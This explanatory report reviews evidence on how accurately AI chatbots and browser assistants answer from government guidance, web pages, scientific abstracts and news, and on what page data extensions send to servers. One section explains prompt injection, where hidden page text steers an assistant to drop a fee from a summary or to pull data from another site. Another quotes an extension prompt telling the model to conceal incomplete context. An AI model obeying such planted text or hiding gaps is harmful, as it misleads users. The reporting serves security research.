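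They then tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and OpenAI's four ChatGPT models on 500. The models had no search tool, so they answered from training, an important difference from GOV.UK Chat and from consumer chatbots that search the web.

Some of the errors could cost people money. According to the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B incorrectly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant to a pregnant woman as available in Scotland. It also gave a small charity the standard tax return deadline without requesting the charity's legal form, which determines both the return and the deadline.

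The models almost never declined to answer. Without example answers in the prompt, their refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen3-32B to 1.4% for Kimi K2, while GOV.UK Chat left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The program that detected refusals misclassified about 0.7% of valid answers as refusals, so most of the models' rates are hardly distinguishable from zero.

Majithia and colleagues conclude that models should decline to answer more often. This is sensible when they lack the information, but low rates of declining don't alone prove a fault. Every question came from a page that contained an answer, so a model that had the page's information had no reason to decline. The wrong answers are better evidence of a fault, because the models lacked the right information and answered anyway.

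The finding on short answers needs more caution. The Open Data Institute reports that accuracy dropped when researchers made models answer more concisely. The researchers did this by adding three example answers to the prompt, not by telling the models to be brief. Six of the 11 models then made fewer claims per answer, and five of those six scored lower. In the table, "extra claims" is the average number of claims in a model's answer beyond the number of facts in the reference answer.

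| Model | Extra claims, no examples | Extra claims, three examples | Score, no examples | Score, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.6 | 15.9 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.8 | 10.2 | 0.797 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 5.0 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 0.810 | 0.820 |

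Most of the drops are small, and the scoring method may explain some of them. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into claims and judged whether the reference answer supported them. The score combines two measures:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

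A lower score doesn't mean that the shorter answers contained a larger share of false statements. For example, a reference answer might contain ten facts. A long answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.89. A short answer with eight claims, seven of them supported, has a higher precision (0.875) but a recall of only 0.7, so it scores 0.78.

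The method can also miss omissions in long answers, because recall counts supported claims rather than the different facts they cover. If the 16 supported claims stated eight of the ten facts twice and left out an exception, recall would still be 1. These results are therefore a poor reason for GOV.UK Chat to write longer answers, especially since it has the guidance in its context and the tested models did not.

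The scores can't be compared with GDS's 90% either, because GDS graded whole answers. The models were also uneven. When given no examples, ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, because some answers scored very low. A user who gets several excellent answers in a row may not expect a bad one.

A newer test suggests that general chatbots still have some of these problems. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

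### Who pays for a wrong answer

A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat generally still owes the tax and may also have to pay a penalty for a late or incorrect return. Which? explains that HMRC may have to stand by wrong advice it gave, but only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and applying the law anyway would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would be left worse off.

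The person who gave a house to their sister might meet some of these conditions. "No capital gains tax" is clear and unconditional, and the owner might not have made the gift otherwise. The difficulty is showing that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. The app repeatedly tells users to check the guidance and links to it, so Which? considers it unlikely that a chatbot error would be enough to overturn a penalty. The winter fuel answer would be an even weaker basis for a claim, because it included advice to check the threshold. (Whether a company must honour what its chatbot tells a customer is a separate legal question.)

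The government describes GOV.UK Chat's reliability inconsistently. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), promises "clear, reliable answers instantly" and presents the chatbot as an alternative to calling a helpline. The guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), describes an experimental tool that can make mistakes and tells users to double-check its answers. Users who double-check every answer will save less time than the press release suggests.

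GDS reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that some people underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. The app now displays a warning before first use and links to sources with every answer. The legal position assumes that readers should open such links, but experiments would have to test whether they do.

LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers. The app keeps a conversation for 90 days, and the government keeps its logs for 12 months, but a landlord who asks about rent in May 2026 normally has until 31 January 2028 to file the tax return for that tax year. By then both records will be gone, and without a screenshot the landlord may be unable to prove what the chatbot answered.

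## Browser assistants that read the page on screen

When the reader types a question in a side panel, a browser assistant extracts the text from whatever page is open, whereas GOV.UK Chat uses a prepared set of pages. The browser assistant rarely has to search for the right document, because the reader has already chosen it. But the model may not receive the same text that the reader sees.

Some of these assistants are built into a browser, such as Gemini in Google's Chrome, Copilot in Microsoft's Edge, and the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Others are extensions, small programs that people add to a browser. Many can also click and type for the user, and their makers call these agents.

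### From the page to the model

Most assistants read the loaded page. To display a page, the browser builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of the page's headings, paragraphs, tables and buttons. An extension can run a script inside the page that copies text from this tree and sends it to the extension maker's server, which adds instructions and passes everything to a model. Chrome itself does something similar, according to *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, an analysis by the search-marketing firm Dejan AI. Because the copy comes from the reader's own browser, it can include information that only a logged-in user sees, such as a bank balance.

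An assistant can send only the page's address to a server, which downloads its own copy. Perplexity's extension did this in early 2025. The server is not logged in as the reader, so for a private page it gets what the site shows to logged-out visitors, often just a login form. Its copy of a public page can also differ from the reader's if the site adapts the page to the visitor's country or earlier choices.

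A few assistants use screenshots of the page. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes WebVoyager, a research agent from 2024 that combined screenshots with the page's text. A screenshot preserves the layout, which helps with tables, but it captures only the visible part of the page, so the software has to scroll to capture the rest.

According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, Gemini uses the current tab by default, and the reader can add up to ten open tabs. A glowing underline marks each tab in use. If the tab holds a Google Doc, Gemini may open the document through the reader's account so that it can refer to the whole text "instead of only what's available within the tab". A tab can therefore hold only part of a long document, and Google describes opening the full text only for its own Workspace pages.

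The source text can also change during a conversation. Google's *Go Live with Gemini in Chrome* explains that the voice version of Gemini switches to the new page when the reader follows a link in the same tab. Someone who moves from a guide to the Act it explains, and then asks whether "the exception" applies, may get an answer about a different exception from the one they meant.

### What seven assistants could read

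In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven assistants by hand on web pages they had built. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable versions. All seven assistants could read text below the visible part of the page and could read pages as a logged-in user sees them.

The browser assistants differed in how they handled embedded frames and hidden elements. An embedded frame is a separate web page displayed inside another, often an advert but sometimes a table, a map or a form. A hidden element is text in the page's code that is not shown on screen. The table lists ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, twice because its Agent Mode behaved differently.

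| Assistant | Embedded frames | Hidden elements | Other open tabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | no | with permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | yes | only through chat memory |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | no |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | no | with permission |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | with permission |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | yes |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |
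| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | same site only |

If a page displays its fee table in an embedded frame, a reader using Edge sees the fees but Copilot doesn't receive them. Asking Copilot whether anything is missing may not help. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it about embedded frames, it answered that nothing in the retrieved content suggested there were any.

Many sites keep the text of a collapsed section in the page as a hidden element until the reader clicks its heading. A guide for tenants might state that a landlord must not unreasonably refuse a pet, and put the exceptions in such a section. An assistant that skips hidden elements could then leave out the exceptions, and a reader who hasn't opened the section would have no reason to suspect it. Opening every section before asking a question is a sensible precaution. An assistant that reads hidden elements avoids this omission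 but may also pick up text that the site's owner no longer displays, such as an expired notice. The Washington test covered hidden elements in general, and sites build collapsed sections in different ways, so it is hard to predict what an assistant will do on a particular page.

Firefox was the easiest to check because its "Summarize page" button displayed in the chat the exact prompt sent to the model, including the page's text. However, nothing in the prompt showed that the page had embedded frames.

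Evidence conflicts on whether Gemini in Chrome can read content embedded from other websites. Dejan AI reports that Chrome removes this content before sending the page, but Gemini read it in the Washington test. The two may have examined different versions or different kinds of frame. The Washington test is better evidence for early 2026 because it was direct, but browsers change often, so both results may be out of date.

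### The audit led by the University of California, Davis

The fullest study of what data these assistants send is an older one, *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025). It audited ten popular extensions for Chrome: ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Harpa, MaxAI, Merlin, Monica, Perplexity, Sider, TinaMind and Wiseone. The version published in August 2025 covers nine, without Wiseone. The most common default model was GPT-4o mini, which has since been replaced.

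Some of the assistants' names are misleading. Claburn pointed out in The Register in March 2025 that Microsoft does not make this Copilot extension, and that neither OpenAI nor Google makes ChatGPT for Google. Desmarais's Euronews report, *AI browsers share sensitive personal data, new study finds* (2025), nevertheless attributes the Copilot extension to Microsoft.

The researchers tested ten assistants on 20 websites, for a total of 200 tests. Ten of the sites were public, including CNN and Wikipedia, and ten required a login, including a university health portal, an email account and a bank. The researchers used their own accounts and passed all traffic through a program that decrypted it. On each site they asked the assistant for a summary and then for something displayed on the page, such as the purpose of a medical visit.

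Nine of the ten extensions sent the material to their maker's server, and the tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent it straight from the browser to OpenAI's site. None recorded scrolling or clicks while the user was not using the assistant, although Sider and Copilot started automatically whenever the user ran a web search. Most of the collection therefore resulted from a user's request, and a model on a remote server needs a page's text to summarise it. The more important differences are in how much else the extensions sent, and to whom.

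Vekaria told Claburn that on the health portal, Sider, Merlin and Harpa sent the page's full code, including medical history. Monica, ChatGPT for Google, MaxAI and Wiseone sent the page's text, title and address. The difference matters little to a patient, because the text also contains their diagnoses. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms. On the US tax agency's refund page, this included a Social Security number, which the assistant would not need in order to explain the page.

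The browser assistant Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, and two others, Harpa and MaxAI, sent the page's address to Mixpanel, another analytics company. A question such as "Can I be dismissed because of this diagnosis?" may reveal as much about the user as a medical record.

Two extensions had more safeguards. Wiseone prompted users for consent on each new website, and Perplexity's server fetched its own copy of the page. In UC Davis' article on the research, also titled *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria called Perplexity the most private assistant in the study. But Perplexity could not answer questions about a page behind a login, so a person who wanted help with a letter in an online benefits account would have had to paste the text into the chat and lose that protection.

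### Profiles and earlier conversations

Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants built a profile of the user. They invented a user, a rich man from southern California who was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports. After searches that revealed these details, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider used all five attributes and tailored holiday suggestions to them, even in a new tab.

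The evidence for profiling from browsing alone is weaker. After visits to ten revealing web pages, Sider and Monica answered "yes" when asked whether the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports. But they gave the same answers in the control test, in which the researchers had disclosed nothing.

The study did not test whether a profile alters answers about a document. A more direct concern for someone reading a law is that earlier conversations could affect later answers. ChatGPT for Google and Wiseone kept their context when the user moved to another page, and Harpa and Copilot sent the full chat history with every new question. An answer about one page could therefore draw on a page the reader had closed, and the reader would look for the supporting passage in the wrong place.

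### Replies and later products

The researchers conclude that collecting medical records and grades broke HIPAA and FERPA, the American laws on health and student records. This is debatable, because those laws mainly bind health providers, insurers, schools and their contractors, and the users had installed the extensions themselves. Desmarais reports that the researchers also consider breaches of the GDPR likely. That law applies to a much wider range of companies.

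According to Claburn's paraphrase in The Register, a HARPA AI spokesperson said that the extension sends information to the cloud for analysis by default, and that anyone who objects can run a model on their own computer. On the extension's store page, as the researchers quote it, HARPA AI promised not to collect or sell user data. But in the March 2025 listing, it also stated that it exchanges page content with model providers when the user queries the AI. The two statements are compatible only if "collect" means something narrower than most users would assume. Merlin discloses in its privacy policy, as Desmarais notes, that it collects personal data from prompts, but few people would think of a medical record open elsewhere in the window as part of their prompt.

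The extensions may have changed since then, and not all newer products use the more private designs. Perplexity's Comet browser, announced in July 2025, read pages as the logged-in user in the Washington test, so it lacks the protection that Vekaria praised in Perplexity's extension. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* summarises a later study of eight browser agents, which found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every product. Seven of the eight sent details of each page to models on remote servers.

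Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks. Another safeguard is Chrome's built-in model, which runs on the user's computer and which small extensions such as Hulmify's *Geminify* offer as an option. A model that fits on a laptop is likely to be weaker than one on a server, so a reader with a difficult legal text may have to choose between privacy and a better answer.

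### Evidence on accuracy

Few studies appear to have measured how accurately these assistants answer questions about a page the reader has open. The success rates that makers and researchers quote usually measure something else, such as how often an agent completes tasks on real websites. *Building Browser Agents* reports that WebVoyager completed 59% of such tasks and a later tool, Browser Use, completed 89.1%, but an agent can complete a task without explaining any passage correctly.

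The Davis audit incidentally found that TinaMind, which read only the part of the page on screen, often failed to reproduce numbers that were there. On the bank's website, several assistants gave wrong transaction amounts or card digits, or left them out. Vekaria and colleagues found that the extensions had missed parts of the page that the site stores in separate "shadow" trees. A stronger model would not have helped in these cases, because it would have received the same incomplete text.

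The audit also captured some of the instructions that extensions send with each question. Harpa's prompt included a sensible instruction not to invent facts, but also one to "avoid mentioning context as incomplete". The developers may have wanted to spare users a disclaimer, but for someone reading a long statute, a warning that the model had received only part of it would be among the most useful things in the answer. RTR's ban on legal disclaimers carries a similar risk, but it does not require the model to conceal a gap in its sources.

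### Text on a page that addresses the assistant

A web page can contain text meant for the assistant instead of the reader. The model receives the page together with the question and the developer's instructions, and it may treat a sentence from the page as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. A seller could use it to make an assistant leave a fee out of its summary of the terms of sale, and the answer would look normal to the customer.

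Most research concerns more dramatic harms than distorted answers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode in which one website used the assistant to get information from another. They found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, provided that a prompt injection succeeds. They consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer because their assistants can do less. However, this ranking is about stolen data and unwanted actions, and even an assistant that can only write text can give a distorted answer.

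An assistant that copies more of the page is also exposed to more of this text. Reading embedded frames may supply a missing table, but it also lets in adverts that the site's owner did not write. Reading hidden elements may supply a collapsed exception, along with text that no reader can see. Skipping hidden elements is only a partial defence, since people who ask for a summary have often not read the visible text either. A statute on an official website is fairly safe in this respect, more so than a news article surrounded by adverts and readers' comments.

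Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* quotes Roesner as saying that some agents mixed information from different websites, probably because they were compressing their memory. A false statement from one page could therefore appear later in an answer about another.

OpenAI has conceded that training a model cannot give perfect protection, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, and Google tries to limit its agent to websites related to the task. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully to the Washington findings, while OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete attack.

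It is harder to establish how often such text succeeds. The Washington researchers checked only whether assistants responded to simple instructions in a page and did not estimate a success rate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety information that developers publish, found that Perplexity had released research on defences but no safety test results for Comet, which had the highest level of autonomy in the index.

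## Science articles and news: how summaries differ from their sources

Few studies have measured how well browser assistants explain the page on screen, but researchers have tested many of the same models on scientific papers and news. They give the model the text in some tests and have it find the text in others. Only the first design isolates faithfulness to the source, because a model that has to find the text can give a wrong answer by accurately reporting the wrong article.

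### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, used the first design, comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. All ten models summarised 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. The four older models, from 2023 or early 2024, also summarised 100 abstracts from general science journals. The researchers tested the six newer models in March 2025, and all ten models now have successors.

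The researchers were looking for *overgeneralisation*, a conclusion in the summary that is broader than the one in the source text. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it took at least one of three forms:

- a generic, which applies a result to a whole category without a word such as "many" ("parental warmth is protective")
- a claim in the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study
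- a recommendation to do something

Two experts coded every text. A third researcher, who did not know where each summary came from, coded 100 of them again and mostly agreed.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 abstracts had one for each prompt.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
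|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's most quoted result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are the figures in the table minus the 20 abstracts that were already general. The 73% figure, for Llama 3.3 70B with the accuracy prompt, understates how often the model overgeneralised when it could, because only 80 abstracts had a restricted conclusion and it broadened 73 of them.

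Other figures from the study sound more dramatic than they are. In the table, 89% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries generalised, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times the share. The study's figure of "39 times" more likely is a ratio of odds, and odds grow very fast as a share approaches 100%.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The table supports this for Llama, and for GPT up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. They also recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised 40 times, and ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralise, did so 41 times. They list ChatGPT-4.5 because its p-value was 0.047, but this is above the study's own corrected threshold of 0.025. It would be fairer to put both models in the middle.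 Claude's count also rose from 19 in version 2 to 40 in version 3.7.

It is unclear how many of these changes would mislead anyone, because the researchers took the original wording as their standard and did not assess whether a broader claim was justified. Top medical journals prefer the past tense for results, while 88 of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals already had a generalised conclusion. So when a model turns "coffee did not increase" into "coffee does not increase", it may only be changing from one scientific style to another. Utrecht University's own news story, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, goes further than the study by stating that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

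### From one trial to a general claim

Some of the changes clearly matter. In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide once a week. The abstract concluded that the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

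The summary keeps the disease and the age group but drops the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. It changes "was better than a placebo" to "is effective", so a parent could think that the drug worked better than other treatments, or that it works for years. The word "safe" does not appear in the abstract's conclusion. The summary also omits that the drug did not reduce weight, which would matter to a parent who hoped it would.

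The same shift can happen to a rule. Suppose a notice reads, "Households that applied between 1 April and 30 September 2025 were entitled to a refund of the fee", and an assistant summarises it as "Households are entitled to a refund of the fee." Someone who applied in October would claim the refund and be refused, and might spend the money before finding out. In one respect this is worse than the scientific case. A broad claim about a drug may turn out to be true, because a drug that worked in a sample will often work for similar people outside it, but someone who applied after 30 September cannot get the refund, however similar their situation.

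Overgeneralization is also harder to spot in a summary of a law, because most rules are already in the present tense. Their limits are in phrases such as "who applied before" or "if the landlord lives in the same building", which short summaries tend to drop.

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. If an article is behind a paywall and the assistant receives only the abstract, even a faithful summary may therefore be overconfident. The ratings share some of the weaknesses of other automatic grading.

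### Human summaries and the request for accuracy

Scientists and journalists exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at how expert writers had summarised the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of generalising were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Five times the odds means less than five times the share of summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, for instance, about 68% of the models' would.

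The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Claude, which had done best on the abstracts. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

Surprisingly, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's count of generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31 to 24. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might bring it about, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The increase could also be due to longer summaries, because a single generalised claim was enough for a summary to be counted, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

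Whatever the cause, an instruction to be accurate is a poor safeguard by itself. Tools such as PolicyBot and RTR's chatbot rely on similar but more specific instructions, and the experiment did not test wording like theirs.

Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is, worked better. At zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most chatbots do not let the user change this setting, but a developer can. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers instruct the model to report results in the past tense. They did not test this, and it would do little for statutes. For those, a closer equivalent would be an instruction to repeat who a rule applies to, from when and on what condition.

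It is less clear why models generalise at all. They may have learned it from scientists' own writing, or from training in which people preferred confident and widely applicable answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another possible reason. It found that laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret generic statements differently, and that models may give a scientist's general statement a wider meaning than the scientist intended.

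No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. Since the trend between versions was uneven, the old percentages are a weak guide to current ones.

### What automatic scores leave out

Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks that other models grade. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, from December 2024, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request about it. The grading models first reject answers that don't address the request, then check whether the document supports every claim in the rest.

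This is a reasonable test of unsupported claims, but it can miss omissions. The incomplete answer about refusing a cat under the invented Rented Homes Act would probably pass both steps, even though it leaves out the exception for landlords who live in the building. To catch the omission, a grader would need a list of the conditions a good answer must include, written by someone who knows the law.

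Automatic checks can also miss overgeneralisation, particularly if they count only contradictions. *SciZoom* (2026) used an automatic measure to check whether shorter summaries of machine-learning papers agreed with longer ones. For every model tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and several small open models, the longer text supported more than 89% of the content and contradicted less than 0.4%. That is a good result, but "the drug is effective" overgeneralises "the drug was effective for 26 weeks" without contradicting it. Such a claim belongs in the remaining tenth or so, which the longer text neither supports nor contradicts, but a lenient grader may mark it as supported.

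*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that models used as graders may also be biased, favouring an answer because of its position in a pair or because it resembles their own output. It also argues that automatic checks are unfair to human writers, who often add background to help the reader, whereas models more often make up what they add. A check that counts everything absent from the source as a hallucination makes human summaries look less reliable than they are.

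### News answers graded by journalists

In the large news studies, the assistant has to find its own sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC organised tests by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible.

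A group of 271 journalists graded 3,062 responses. The published percentages cover the 2,709 responses to the 30 questions that every broadcaster asked. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the reader or otherwise seriously weaken the response.

The journalists judged accuracy and sourcing separately. They found that 20% of responses had significant accuracy issues, such as false claims or wrong quotations, and 31% had significant sourcing issues, where the cited sources didn't support the claims. This is close to the distinction between being correct and being faithful to a source. For example, one Copilot answer said NATO had 30 members. It accurately cited a 2023 article, but Sweden's accession had since brought the number to 32.

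However, the sourcing figure also includes responses that didn't link to a specific page, which was mainly a problem with Gemini. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its responses, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants, while all four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues (18% to 22%). Without Gemini, the headline figure of 45% would fall to about 34%. Of the responses that drew on a broadcaster's own content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation, which is a better indication of faithfulness.

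Several answers misstated the scope of a law. According to a Gemini answer, buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law banned selling and supplying them. Perplexity described surrogacy as prohibited in Czechia, where the law does not regulate it. The accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) classifies the surrogacy answer as "inaccurate scope or generalization", along with a ChatGPT answer that gave the number of British bird flu cases as the total for the UK and Europe.

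The journalists also found significant gaps in context in 14% of responses. In the clearest example, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader would conclude that climate change had intensified 11% of the events analysed, when the correct figure is 86%. Searching the article for the numbers would not reveal the error, because both 219 and 25 appear in it.

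The graders were journalists at the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants used, and the EBU is pressing AI companies to change how they treat news. The organisers did hide the assistants' names from the graders and checked the significant issues afterwards. But nobody graded human-written answers by the same rules, so it is hard to know how unusual 45% is.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Some of the assistants were paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

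### Same-day news in 2026

A more recent audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on the narrower task of answering multiple-choice questions about specific details in news articles, such as a figure or a place. The researchers took articles from six BBC services every day from 9 to 22 February 2026 and used Gemini 3 Flash to turn them into 2,100 questions. Six models with web search answered every question, giving 12,600 responses.

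The best models did very well, as the second column of the table shows. The other columns come from a smaller test with false premises.

| Model | Correct, all questions (%) | Correct, false-premise questions (%) | False premises noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 19 | 36 |
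| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | – | – |

Multiple choice makes the task easier. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without answer options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

More than 70% of the errors came from the search. In 39% of cases the model found nothing useful, and in 33% it found an article on the same subject with different details. Accuracy was lowest for Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a model answered 10% after finding an English page that gave 10–12%. For questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) notes that all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. The BBC also restricts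 AI companies' access to its site, so some models may have been unable to open the original article.

Misreading a source was rare by comparison. Misunderstanding the right article caused 49 errors, and dropping or misapplying a qualifier such as "proposed" caused 23, together about 0.6% of all responses. The apparent conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee may reflect the very different tasks, since a model that picks one of five figures cannot overgeneralise or leave out an exception. The audit therefore shows that these models can find a detail in an article, but shows much less about how they would summarise it.

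In another 123 errors (8%), a model found the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior knowledge. An assistant could make the same mistake even with the right page in its context. Three language models sorted the errors into categories, and all three agreed on only 55% of them, so the counts for the smaller categories are approximate.

For the false-premise test, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC article gave a figure of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Models were therefore expected to choose "Insufficient information to answer" rather than 53%.

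GPT-5 noticed only 36% of the false premises, a clear weakness that also appeared in the GDPR tests. But the low scores for correct answers are partly due to the multiple-choice format. In a chat, a good assistant would answer the same question by saying that the figure was 53% and came from a different organisation. Multiple choice doesn't allow this, which may explain why Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false premises but got only 46% of the questions right. The researchers attribute Grok 4's lead to better search, but they treat abstaining as the correct answer, and better search does not obviously lead a model to abstain more often.

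### Research reports by current models

The newest evidence on overstated conclusions concerns research agents, which search for many documents and write a report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call the problem *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A claim is smoothed if it draws on several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

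Their method partly solves the problem with omissions. For each main claim in a report, one model searches the cited documents for support and another for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. A third then rates the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means the claim is materially misleading.

On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of claims that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, with a score of 4 or 5, made up 2% to 6% of claims for the first four systems and 35% for Gemini. Claude had an advantage in the 2025 experiment but not on this task.

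These rates also do not measure faithfulness alone, because the agents chose their own documents and did not always open them. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. An assistant given the full text of one law or article avoids that problem and has fewer conflicting sources to reconcile. It can still leave out a condition in the text, as the older models did with single abstracts.

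## Experiments with non-expert readers: understanding and trust

Only experiments with readers can show how people interpret an assistant's answers. Grading the answers isn't enough, because a faithful explanation may still confuse readers, and a wrong one does no harm if they notice the mistake. Few of these experiments use laws or official guidance, and most tested models from 2023 or 2024, often with imagined situations in which participants had nothing to lose.

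### How well people read without help

Many people hardly read such texts. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent received the app's full privacy policy in one of six layouts and then answered six questions from memory. The 46 parents who saw plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it and scored 52% on average. Only eight got at least five answers right, but about 82% agreed afterwards that they understood the privacy terms.

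Understanding made no visible difference to the parents' decisions. In the three layouts that let parents consent whatever their score, 107 of the 110 parents with fewer than five correct answers consented, as did 31 of the 32 with five or more.

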